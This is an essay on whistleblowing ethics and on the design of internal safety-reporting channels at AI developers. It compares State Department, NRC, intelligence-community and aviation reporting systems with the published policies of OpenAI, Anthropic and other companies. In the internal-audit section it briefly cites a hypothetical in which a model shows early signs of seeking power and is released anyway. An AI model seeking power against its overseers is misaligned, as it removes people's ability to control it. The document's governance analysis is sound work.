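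According to Jing, the legal scholars Richard Haigh and Peter Bowal believe that conscience both judges a person's conduct and tells her what is wrong, so whistleblowing frees her conscience from an error that her organisation has forced on it. Jing draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault to argue that conscience is not independent in this way, because people learn their moral codes from the institutions that train and watch them, and then watch themselves. A man who denounced a woman to the church for witchcraft was also following his conscience, and Jing concludes that no absolute line divides whistleblowers from informers. Jing instead values whistleblowing for the act of telling, through which the speaker refuses an identity that others have imposed.

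Jing concedes that this allows for "great liars". That is a serious problem, because people who live below a dam need to know whether it is weak, and a speaker's self-transformation doesn't help them if she is wrong. But a narrower version of the point holds. An employee's sense of what is worth reporting comes partly from her employer, and a researcher whose colleagues all treat a skipped test as normal may never feel that anything is wrong.

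Mansbach's *Whistleblowing as Fearless Speech* (2011), a chapter in Lewis and Vandekerckhove's *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011), also draws on Foucault's late work but gives a more hopeful account. It compares whistleblowers with speakers in ancient Greece who practised *parrhesia*, or frank speech. Such a speaker tells the truth to someone who can hurt her because she recognises a duty to help others. Foucault's definition therefore includes both freedom and duty, since nobody forces her to speak but she believes she must.

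In Mansbach's account, an employee at first accepts her place in the company's hierarchy and takes some of her identity from it. When the company asks her to cooperate in wrongdoing, she starts to experience the same hierarchy as oppression, and by speaking out she recovers a voice that her employer had controlled. Mansbach excludes people who inform for a reward. He also thinks that fearless speech cannot become a mass practice, because a society that needed one would have police, tax agencies and other institutions that no longer worked. Here he disagrees with the organisational-duty view, which makes reporting ordinary. His account suits the person who confronts a powerful employer alone, but it offers little guidance to someone designing a channel, who should want reporting to take as little courage as possible.

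### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces his post, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of gambling with people's lives.

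He explained the charge in the rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, and that people at Anthropic understood them but were trying to get there first because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company. He was hopeful that American developers could agree on pace, and said that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also urged researchers at AI companies to consider using the moment to demand different conditions. Yet he believed that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which reported what he had told the Wall Street Journal. He objected that no company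 could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no immediate comment, but that Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that he thought the company was doing its best but was not on course to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes a wider debate among researchers about oversight and stronger safeguards. Coxon had not expected his departure to slow the race.

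Nearly everything he said was judgement. He described no failed test and published no internal document. He came closest to a disclosure when he said that executives and senior researchers who choose measured words for the press express fear in private. The public would want to know this if it is true, but he named nobody, so outsiders could not check it. Hubinger's reply confirms it for at most one person, who was willing to speak publicly anyway.

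Arguments from conscience fit Coxon well, because he refused to take part and explained why. De George's conditions would not have obliged him to post anything, since he offered no documents and doubted he would change much. His departure ended his contribution under Davis's theory, whatever he said about it. Nobody could reasonably have required him to publish his opinion of his industry. If he had known that the company was hiding a dangerous test result, the people at risk would have had a claim to that information whether or not he wanted to share it. An employer has a legitimate interest in keeping many of its test results confidential, but a much weaker one in stopping a former employee from saying that its strategy is reckless.

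Judgement is harder to separate from fact when a person's job is to judge. If a company pays a researcher to decide whether a model is safe, her honest opinion is information that the board needs and cannot get elsewhere. She may keep her views on the AI race to herself, but freedom of conscience does not justify signing off a model she believes is dangerous.

### Responsible or liable?

Employers have written rules for decisions that the philosophers leave to the individual. In 2008 Eva Tsahuridu and Wim Vandekerckhove asked whether workplace whistleblowing policies make employees responsible or merely liable, and described two extreme positions. One is that these policies and the laws behind them let people act on their own moral judgement at work, because employers may no longer punish them for it. The other is that the policies protect the organisation, give it another way to control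 its staff, and make employees answerable for its ethics.

The history of American policy gives the second position considerable support. In the Lewis and Vandekerckhove collection, Richard Moberly and Lindsey Wylie explain that the corporate codes of ethics of the 1970s rarely included instructions for reporting misconduct. In 1991 federal sentencing guidelines began offering lower penalties to convicted companies with an "effective" compliance system, and a 2004 revision specified that staff must be able to report without fear of retaliation. Courts added incentives too. In 1996 a Delaware court held that a director who set up an adequate reporting system could defeat a claim that he had neglected his duties, and two years later the Supreme Court let companies use an internal grievance procedure in their defence against sexual harassment claims. A company could therefore benefit from having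 a channel even if its managers cared little about the reports.

Moberly and Wylie examined the codes of 90 listed companies. They found that the promises to whistleblowers may be broader than the protection in American law, but that employees may be unable to enforce many of them, because most American employers can dismiss staff at will. The same rule lets a company dismiss an employee who fails to make a report its code requires, while an employee who does report may have no remedy under the code if the company breaks its promise not to retaliate.

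Suppose company policy requires the engineer to report safety problems, but she keeps quiet and the untested model then damages a hospital's computers. If investigators discover that she knew about the missing tests, the company can blame the accident on her failure to follow policy, even though her managers had the power to delay the model's use and she did not. If she had reported the problem and her manager had ignored her, the record would show the manager's failure instead, but only if the policy required someone to receive her report, decide what to do about it and write the decision down. Without that requirement, the policy makes her accountable but gives her no way to influence the outcome.

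This doesn't prove that the companies in the study were cynical, and a policy that a company adopts to satisfy its lawyers may still help a worried employee. The same policy can give some moral responsibility to an employee who gets an answer and keeps her job, while only giving a colleague with a worse manager in another department something new to be blamed for.

### Should reporting be mandatory?

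Some of the codes that Moberly and Wylie describe encourage employees to report misconduct, and others require it. Requiring it makes most sense for dangers that outsiders cannot see. If twenty people know that safety tests never took place, each may assume that someone else will report it, and a rule that binds all twenty removes that excuse. A duty also makes reporting less personal, because an engineer can tell her colleagues that she had no choice. This partly weakens the charge of disloyalty, and her manager can no longer ask her to keep quiet as a favour.

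However, a duty to report what they know gives people a reason not to find out. Others will protect themselves by reporting everything, and investigators may then miss serious reports among the trivial ones. Employees who helped cause a problem may have to report themselves before they know how the company will treat them. An employer can also enforce the duty selectively, for example by dismissing an employee it finds troublesome for reporting a day late. Perhaps worst, employees usually owe these duties to the company. If they must tell management first or lose their jobs, management gains control of information that the public may have a stronger claim to.

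A person can freely take on a duty to speak up by accepting a post that carries it, which weakens the objection that nobody can act from conscience under orders. Mansbach mentions that a king's adviser under the Hellenistic monarchs had to speak frankly, partly to temper the king's power. This suggests a limited rule under which people whose jobs include safety must report serious facts internally, and somebody must answer them. The rule should not penalise anyone who went to a regulator first. Extending it to every employee would put the heaviest burden on people with the least power to fix anything. Compulsory disclosure to the press would be worse still, because it would demand the sacrifice that De George's fifth condition excuses people from making.

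### After the report

Even a voluntary reporter gives up control of her report once she files it. Suppose the engineer reports the missing tests, and her manager then promises privately to run them next month. She now wants to withdraw the report, because she has what she wanted and does not want to get him into trouble. She could take it back if it were only an expression of her conscience, but the company now knows that people may be in danger and ought to investigate whatever she prefers. Investigators may look into colleagues she never meant to accuse, or find that she made a mistake herself.

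An employee who reports a concern should be able to make some decisions, such as whom to approach first, and investigators should not reveal her name more widely than they must. They should also keep her informed of what they are doing. EDHEC (2026), a French business school, summarises Vandekerckhove's advice to organisations, which includes offering several channels, responding quickly, explaining the steps, and regularly telling employees about progress and about the legal limits on what the organisation can say. Those limits matter because a colleague under investigation also has a claim to privacy. Progress updates do not restore the employee's control, but without them she cannot know whether the report has failed and she should take the matter elsewhere. The organisation should also tell her before she files that she may not be able to withdraw the report.

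Anonymity lets her keep more control but makes it harder for others to judge what she says. An investigator who cannot reach her cannot ask how she knows, whether she saw the test schedule herself, or whether she has left anything out. The people she accuses may also find it harder to respond, so Bok's requirement of fairness is especially relevant to anonymous reports. Defenders of anonymity argue that many reports would not be made without it. Mark Felt, the FBI official who helped to expose Watergate, hid his identity for more than thirty years. Mansbach still counts him as a fearless speaker, although he thinks Felt probably hid out of fear.

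How much anonymity weakens a report depends on the evidence the reporter can provide. If the engineer sends the published promise, the date on which the company began to use the model and the empty test log, an investigator can check all three without knowing who she is. If she reports a remark she overheard in a meeting, the investigator must rely almost entirely on her word, and the details that would make the report credible might also identify her. Some channels reduce this problem by letting investigators exchange messages with a reporter without learning her name. A warning like Coxon's would be much less persuasive if it were anonymous, because readers took his seriously on account of where he had worked and what he was giving up.

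## What should an internal safety reporting channel look like on these theories?

Suppose the engineer's company decides, before anyone has complained, to build a channel that could deal properly with a report about missing safety tests. A last-resort theorist would ask whether the channel is good enough that she ought to try it before going outside. An organisational-duty theorist would ask whether anyone has to answer her. To satisfy both, the company needs a channel with these features:

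1. The person who receives a report does not work for anyone it criticises.
2. Investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter.
3. The company must respond by a deadline.
4. The reporter receives an answer with reasons.
5. She can appeal to the board of directors.
6. The company keeps a record that overseers can inspect.
7. If the channel fails, she can take the concern elsewhere without punishment.

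### The reasons for each requirement

The manager who deployed the model early cannot fairly judge a report that he should have waited. Estlund's argument for deferring to an institution depends on the institution's process being more reliable than one employee's judgement, which is hard to believe when the accused manager controls that process. The independence of the person who receives the report depends on who sets her pay and who can dismiss her. A compliance officer who works for the chief executive is independent of a research manager, but not of the chief executive. Independence also benefits the accused manager, because a recipient with no stake in the outcome can clear him convincingly.

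Two-way contact lets an investigator ask an anonymous reporter where she saw the empty test log. It also matters to the last-resort view because Boot accepts fear of retaliation as a reason to skip internal routes, and that reason no longer applies if the channel removes the fear. In a team of five, however, the facts alone may identify the reporter, so the company should limit who reads the original report.

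The last-resort view leaves open who decides when ordinary remedies have failed, and a deadline helps with this. If the company promises an answer within thirty days and gives none, the engineer does not have to argue about whether one more letter would have helped. But thirty days is too long if the company plans to give the model wider access within days. Someone must quickly decide whether to pause that plan, and can then take longer to find out what happened.

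The organisational-duty view requires a reasoned answer because an organisation that never explains itself is not answering for what it does. Giving reasons also addresses Sagar's worry that an insider sees only part of the picture. For example, another team may have run the tests and stored the results elsewhere. Telling the insider this would resolve her concern, while only thanking her for speaking up would not. The company can usually tell her more than it would tell the public because she already works under a confidentiality agreement.

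The appeal goes to the board because directors can overrule or replace the executives. Non-executive directors should hear it, and they should read the original report as well as management's summary.

The record of past reports serves people who were not involved in the original cases. Five reports of late tests from different teams would reveal a habit, even if each report looked trivial alone. The record should contain each allegation, the dates, the decision and the reasons, with names in a separate file, and management should not be able to alter it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that outsiders check whether a developer follows its safety framework, which is its published plan for managing severe risks. The reviewers could read internal reports and interview staff, who may tell them things that senior management has not heard. If they could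 also read the record, they would know whether the company had already received a warning and what it did next.

The engineer needs a way to report outside the company because the directors may have approved the decision that worries her. The company can name the outside bodies she may approach and promise not to punish her for doing so. That promise covers only the company's own conduct, though, and cannot give a regulator the power to investigate.

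### Where the requirements conflict

On the last-resort view, the engineer should try internal routes first. But if whistleblowing is partly a matter of conscience, she should have some freedom to choose her audience, and she may know better than whoever wrote the policy which of her superiors she can trust. Improving the channel can make this conflict worse. An optional right of appeal to the board helps her, but requiring her to use it before going outside gives the company another chance to delay her.

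The company can reduce the conflict by making appeals optional and treating a single missed deadline or reply without reasons as a failure of the channel. It can also require only people who want to go to the press to try internal routes first. A regulator can keep the information confidential and has public authority to investigate, so there is much less reason to make someone wait before approaching one.

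The need for independent investigators conflicts with the need for knowledgeable ones, because the people who best understand a safety test are often those who ran it or decided not to run it. An investigator from another department may depend on their explanations, while one from another company would need access to the developer's secrets. Anonymity can also conflict with record-keeping, because a log detailed enough for overseers to check may reveal who filed the report.

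Governments have had to settle similar conflicts for their own staff. *Stifling Dissent*, published in 2020 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compares the channels through which employees of six US agencies can challenge policy. It separates channels that only make sure leaders hear a dissenting view from those that investigate the disputed question and reach a conclusion. The State Department has the best-known channel of the first kind.

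### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War, partly because of leaks. In November 1970 more than fifty diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and it reached the press. Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department dismiss the signers. The department did not dismiss them. A year later, the first instructions for dissenters stressed that dissent should stay "in-house", at least at first. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that the instructions did not oblige the department to act on a dissent. In 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for responding to dissents.

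The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998 edition) lets employees who are US citizens, but not contractors, send messages disagreeing with a foreign policy. Employees should try ordinary channels first, but they don't need anyone's clearance to send a message. An ambassador who receives one from an employee must transmit it promptly, even if he disagrees with it. The Policy Planning Staff immediately sends copies to the Secretary of State, three other senior officials and the chair of the Open Forum. It acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, after clearing the reply with the chair. It may reject a message that does not meet the channel's criteria. The rules provide no appeal against a rejection or a reply, but an employee who suffers reprisals can complain to the department's inspector general, who investigates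 and recommends action.

When the Congressional Research Service (2017) described the channel, the State Department's manual still included the promise of serious, high-level review. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked the manual's entries for the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum as "currently under review", so it is unclear who would check a reply now.

The channel's main weakness is that messages go to the person whose policy they criticise. Former employees told the Project On Government Oversight that replies may just repeat the administration's position. *Defending Development* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026) reports that ten officers sent a message in March 2025 opposing the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. One of them, Andrea Capellán, told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message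 existed. If only the chief executive of a company received safety reports, he could likewise deny that one existed, but directors with their own copies could contradict him.

An older case shows how confidentiality can protect senior officials instead of the dissenter. Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who led the State Department's work on Cyprus, had used the channel to criticise American policy there. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed his message. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, argued that releasing it would be a disservice to diplomats who had written in confidence, and persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed passages from several documents. Boyatt later wrote that his decision to keep his dissent inside the department had "haunted" him. A rule that let the author waive confidentiality would have weakened Kissinger's excuse for withholding the message.

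A developer could copy the delivery rules almost unchanged, since they require little more than a list of recipients and an office that has to reply. It could forbid managers from holding a report against its author in performance reviews, as the State Department does for dissent messages. It could also let an elected staff representative read each reply before it goes out, a role similar to the one the Open Forum's chair had. It could exempt safety reports from its confidentiality agreements, much as the State Department exempts dissent messages from the review it requires of employees' public statements. But no company can create a statutory inspector general or a congressional committee with the power to subpoena a message.

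### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, created its procedure in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. An employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion" against a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted, and the agency must then decide the disputed question. A separate non-concurrence process covers positions still in draft.

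The objector should normally try to settle the matter informally first. If she cannot, a programme manager checks her filing and helps to set up a review panel. Under the rules the Project On Government Oversight described in 2020, the panel had at least three members with relevant expertise, if possible from outside the chains of command involved. The agency encouraged the objector to supply a list of candidates, and one member was to come from it. Once all parties had approved a summary of the issues, the panel read documents, interviewed staff and wrote a report. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, made the decision. An objector who wanted to stay anonymous could use a surrogate to pass questions and answers between her and the panel.

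The current directive, which the NRC approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023), sets a goal of 135 business days for the decision. The manager must give the objector reasons and set completion dates for any follow-up work. If the objector appeals, the case goes to the agency's Executive Director for Operations, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports directly to them. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days, and senior officials can extend both periods. The objector keeps a separate right to take safety concerns to the inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints.

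These periods would be too long for many disputes at an AI company, and they can be too long for a nuclear plant too. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator out of service. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and at least one NRC employee formally opposed the agency's approval. A review that took 135 business days, or about six months, would finish long after a 62-day extension had expired, so it could improve only later decisions. The directive does instruct senior managers to act when a filing appears to have immediate safety significance, and an AI company would need that provision most.

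The NRC has tried to speed up the procedure. In 2018 an internal report recommended letting the deciding manager appoint a smaller panel, or none, if he thought a fuller review was unnecessary. This would save time on weak objections, but it would also let him decide how closely anyone examined his own office's position. The 2023 directive added a "rapid resolution" process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) drew on a workshop where participants were still discussing how to improve the system.

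The NRC's process is the best public model for a technical dispute at a developer. The company could copy the surrogate, the agreed summary of issues and the objector's say over one panel member. Like the NRC, it could also let her ask for the file to be published, with or without her name, subject to a check for sensitive information. It would struggle to find a panel as disinterested as the NRC's. NRC staff do not earn more when a reactor keeps running, but a panel of the objector's colleagues might all own shares whose value depends on the next release. At least one member should therefore come from outside the company. The objector's alternatives also depend on Congress, which created the bodies she can turn to and gave them their powers.

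### Urgent concerns in the intelligence agencies

Intelligence staff cannot lawfully take classified evidence to any outsider they trust. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave them and intelligence contractors a way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The term covers serious or flagrant abuses and breaches of law in intelligence activities, false statements to Congress, and reprisals against people who report such concerns, but not differences of opinion about public policy.

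As the procedure stood in 2019, the employee took her complaint to an inspector general, who had 14 days to decide whether it appeared credible. If it did, he sent it to the head of the agency, or to the Director of National Intelligence if he was the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole. That official had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress, with any comments. If the inspector general did not find it credible, the employee could contact the committees herself, but only after giving notice through him and following the agency head's directions on how to contact them securely. She could not ask a court to review either official's actions.

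The procedure broke down that year over a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers advised that it was not an "urgent concern" under the statute, and he did not forward it within the seven days. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed but did not reveal its contents, and they received it after weeks of public pressure. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern.

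A developer could copy the two short deadlines and the amended rule, under which the recipient alone decides whether a report qualifies. It should also let the recipient tell the board that a report exists, even if an executive objects to sharing its contents, because directors who know about it can demand to see it. The company could protect the recipient from being dismissed, as Atkinson was, by requiring the independent directors' consent. The final step is harder to reproduce because congressional committees can lawfully receive secrets, summon officials and withhold money from an agency, while a company's board can do these things only within the company.

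The public channels also divide reports by subject, which a developer should avoid. The Dissent Channel sends allegations of lawbreaking to the inspector general, while the chairman of the inspectors general's council said in 2018 that they "are not to settle policy disputes". The engineer does not know whether skipping the tests was illegal, a breach of company policy or a decision that someone had the authority to make. If she has to choose the right form, she may choose wrongly and receive a rejection instead of an answer. A single office should accept every safety report and decide who should investigate it.

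### Reporting hazards without accusing anyone

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of near misses and other hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Its origins show that a company's own channel may not warn other companies about a hazard they share. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about how low they could safely fly. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

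The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting them in 1976. A pilot now sends her report to NASA, where analysts read it and may telephone her with questions. They then remove her name and other identifying details, return the identifying part of the form to her as proof that she filed it, and add the rest to a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can correct it. This protection does not cover reports about accidents and crimes.

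NASA does not have to rule on a report, and the pilot has no appeal, because she has not accused anyone and NASA could not order a remedy. In return for reporting, the FAA generally imposes no penalty for an inadvertent violation if she reported it within ten days and meets other conditions, such as a clean record over the previous five years.

A developer could run a similar system alongside its complaints channel. A researcher who accidentally gave a model access to the wrong network could describe what happened, and colleagues could learn from it without investigating her. The company can promise not to discipline her, but only a regulator can promise not to penalise the company or its staff. To share reports with each other, competitors would also need a neutral body they all trusted, as airlines and pilots trust NASA.

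This system suits the engineer's case only if the tests were missed by accident. If two teams each thought the other had run them, an anonymous account would be enough to correct the procedure. If a manager deliberately skipped them to save time, someone has to ask him why, and removing every identifying detail would make that impossible.

### Internal audit as the recipient

Many large companies already have an internal audit team, which resembles an inspector general's office. It examines whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors instead of senior management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that it also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens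 to dismiss her if she speaks up. Internal audit could take her case to the board and advise her on how to protect herself. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical role for auditors.

Schuett's proposal eases the conflict between independence and secrecy. The auditors work for the company but not for the research lead, so the engineer can show them sensitive evidence without sending it outside. They could also help the board hear appeals. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they would otherwise hear mostly management's side of a dispute. He also wants auditors to check whether a developer follows its safety framework. With that power, they could open the test log without asking the engineer's manager for it.

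Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. The board's audit committee should therefore appoint the head of audit, set her pay and approve any dismissal. He also expects few candidates to understand both auditing and AI. This shortage may matter less for whistleblowing, because auditors do not have to settle technical questions themselves. They could receive the report, protect the reporter's identity and keep the record, while a panel like the NRC's examined the model. When Schuett wrote, he found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function.

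Auditors can also have a conflict of interest. If they had approved the company's testing procedure a month before the engineer reported that nobody followed it, her report would also be a criticism of them, and they would have a reason to play it down. The channel therefore needs a second recipient, such as an independent director or an outside law firm that the board has hired. Both answer to the board, so if the board itself had agreed to skip the tests, she would need a recipient outside the company.

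## What do AI companies' channels promise, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their rules for outsiders to see how a report is supposed to be handled once it is filed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published only fragments, so most of what outsiders know about their channels comes from the companies' answers to a survey.

### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI's thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (version of 12 January 2026) replaced a three-page policy from October 2024. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. The main text leaves out former employees, but an appendix protects them in the EU where the law requires it. Under the policy, contractors should tell their own employer first if the problem does not involve OpenAI's employees and is not an emergency.

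OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct breaks the law or a company policy, or endangers people in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, other people or society. An employee can therefore raise a safety concern even if no one has broken a rule. This partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 open letter that many serious risks were not yet illegal.

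If the engineer worked at OpenAI, her report about the missing tests would be hard to classify. The company's examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Its examples of misconduct include intentional violations of its policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. Her report would count as a misconduct report if her manager skipped the tests on purpose, but she does not know whether he did.

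The label matters because OpenAI handles the two kinds differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, which gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and later shares the outcome as far as privacy and the law allow. It may also notify the board's audit committee of a serious allegation.

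When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people made the decision in question with sufficient information. It may conclude that they did, or pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for it.

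There is a reasonable case for treating safety concerns this way, because researchers often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule them. Checking that the decision-makers had the facts would help if the head of research wrongly believed the tests had taken place. But if he knew they had not and went ahead anyway, Compliance could close the matter on the grounds that the right person had made an informed decision, and the engineer would have learned little about why the company broke its public promise.

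An OpenAI employee with a safety concern can report it through the Integrity Line, an online system that accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance exchange messages with the people who submit them. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify them. The employee can also go to Compliance openly or raise the concern in ordinary meetings, which is what OpenAI prefers for safety concerns. Someone reporting misconduct has more recipients to choose from, including managers, human resources, the legal department and the security investigators.

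The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI staff, had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before the critique arrived. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, because lawyers whose job is to defend the company had a conflict of interest when they handled reports against it. But it could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department and the executives. It also found no way for someone who disagrees with the outcome of their report to appeal or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI praised the new deadlines, but they appear only in the part of the policy about misconduct.

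OpenAI defines retaliation broadly to include dismissal, demotion, harassment and subtler treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone who raised a concern. To be protected, the reporter needs only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". This is reasonable because a report should not shield poor work from criticism, but a harsh performance review is also an easy way to punish someone, and the company decides whether the review was honest. In some kinds of misconduct cases, OpenAI may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation, but that check would miss retaliation in a later annual review.

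Employees may report to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI first. The policy names several, including Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general's hotline for AI safety reports. Its only mention of a similar freedom to approach journalists is in the appendix, in a description of EU law. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include leaks to the media and unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, so a colleague could use the Integrity Line to report someone who had gone to the press. The accusation against the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would also fit these examples.

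### A report at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Reports of other misconduct fall under unpublished policies. At Anthropic, the engineer could use the published process if the missing tests were part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but she would need to report under an unpublished policy if the company had promised them only in a speech or a letter to a regulator.

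When the reporting policy came out in December 2025, anonymous reports went through a tool from NAVEX, an outside supplier, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had already promised staff an anonymous way to notify the officer. Since he is responsible for carrying out that policy, many reports of a breach are partly about his own work. A report about his conduct went to Anthropic's president instead.

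Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised its reporting policy internally that month. It posted the revised reporting policy on 24 March, according to the update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The revision added reporting channels, aligned the rules with the rewritten scaling policy and let employees ask informally about possible violations. Informal inquiries could help someone like the engineer, who may want to ask whether a test was compulsory before she accuses anyone of skipping it.

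The rewrite also changed what employees can report, because a breach depends on what the company has promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in the new version. An employee who sees development continue where the old text required a pause may no longer have a breach to report, even if the danger is the same.

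A smaller case in Anthropic's log shows how this can happen. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may have been a good reason, but the company could also respond to an employee's report of a missed deadline by changing the deadline, and a channel that deals only with compliance would give her no obvious way to object.

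In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened outside oversight of its risk reports by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose its directors, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust would also be a natural recipient for whistleblowers' reports about senior executives. In July, however, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for such reports, for deadlines to acknowledge a report or give feedback, or for a right of appeal.

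### What other companies have made public

Google DeepMind relies on Google's code of conduct, which lists people to whom staff and contractors can take concerns and forbids retaliation. Outsiders cannot read the detailed rules, but in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google said they covered breaches of its safety framework, credible safety concerns even where no rule was broken, and misleading statements to regulators or evaluators. On deadlines, Google chose the survey's most generous option: an acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to go to the company's leaders or to regulators if it missed them. That would be a better promise than OpenAI's if the internal rules match Google's answer.

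Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is not publicly available. Meta told the Future of Life Institute, for the institute's July 2026 index, that it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks. The procedure would let employees report breaches of Meta's safety framework, or catastrophic dangers, anonymously if they wished. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, though some would probably concern the chief AI officer's own decisions.

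xAI disclosed much less. Its survey answers from 2025 describe a policy that covers violations of law and lets staff report anonymously, but without specified technical measures to protect their identity. The company chose "none" when asked about deadlines and about the forms of retaliation that its policy expressly prohibits. If skipping the promised tests was legal, the engineer would have nothing to report under such a policy.

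Mistral, a French developer, says it has a formal whistleblower policy but has not published it. The Future of Life Institute found no public policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and only a few general provisions in Alibaba's code of ethics. The institute also mentions Microsoft, which is not among the nine companies it grades, as a large company that is open about its internal whistleblowing system, and says that such companies publish annual statistics on their systems.

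### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute grades whistleblowing policies on 29 items in five groups:

- how people can report and who may do so;
- protection from retaliation;
- how the company investigates;
- how it oversees and checks the whole system;
- provisions specific to AI safety.

Most of the items come from an international standard, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblower directive. Each item receives a mark from 0 to 10, and the overall score is the average of the five groups. The marks are based on public documents and the companies' answers to the survey. An item with no information receives a zero, so a zero may mean that a company lacks a safeguard or that it has not disclosed it.

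When the Future of Life Institute assessed the companies in November 2025, it used OpenAI's older policy, and Anthropic had not yet published its own. The institute's July 2026 assessment took into account OpenAI's newer policy and Anthropic's.

| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
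| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

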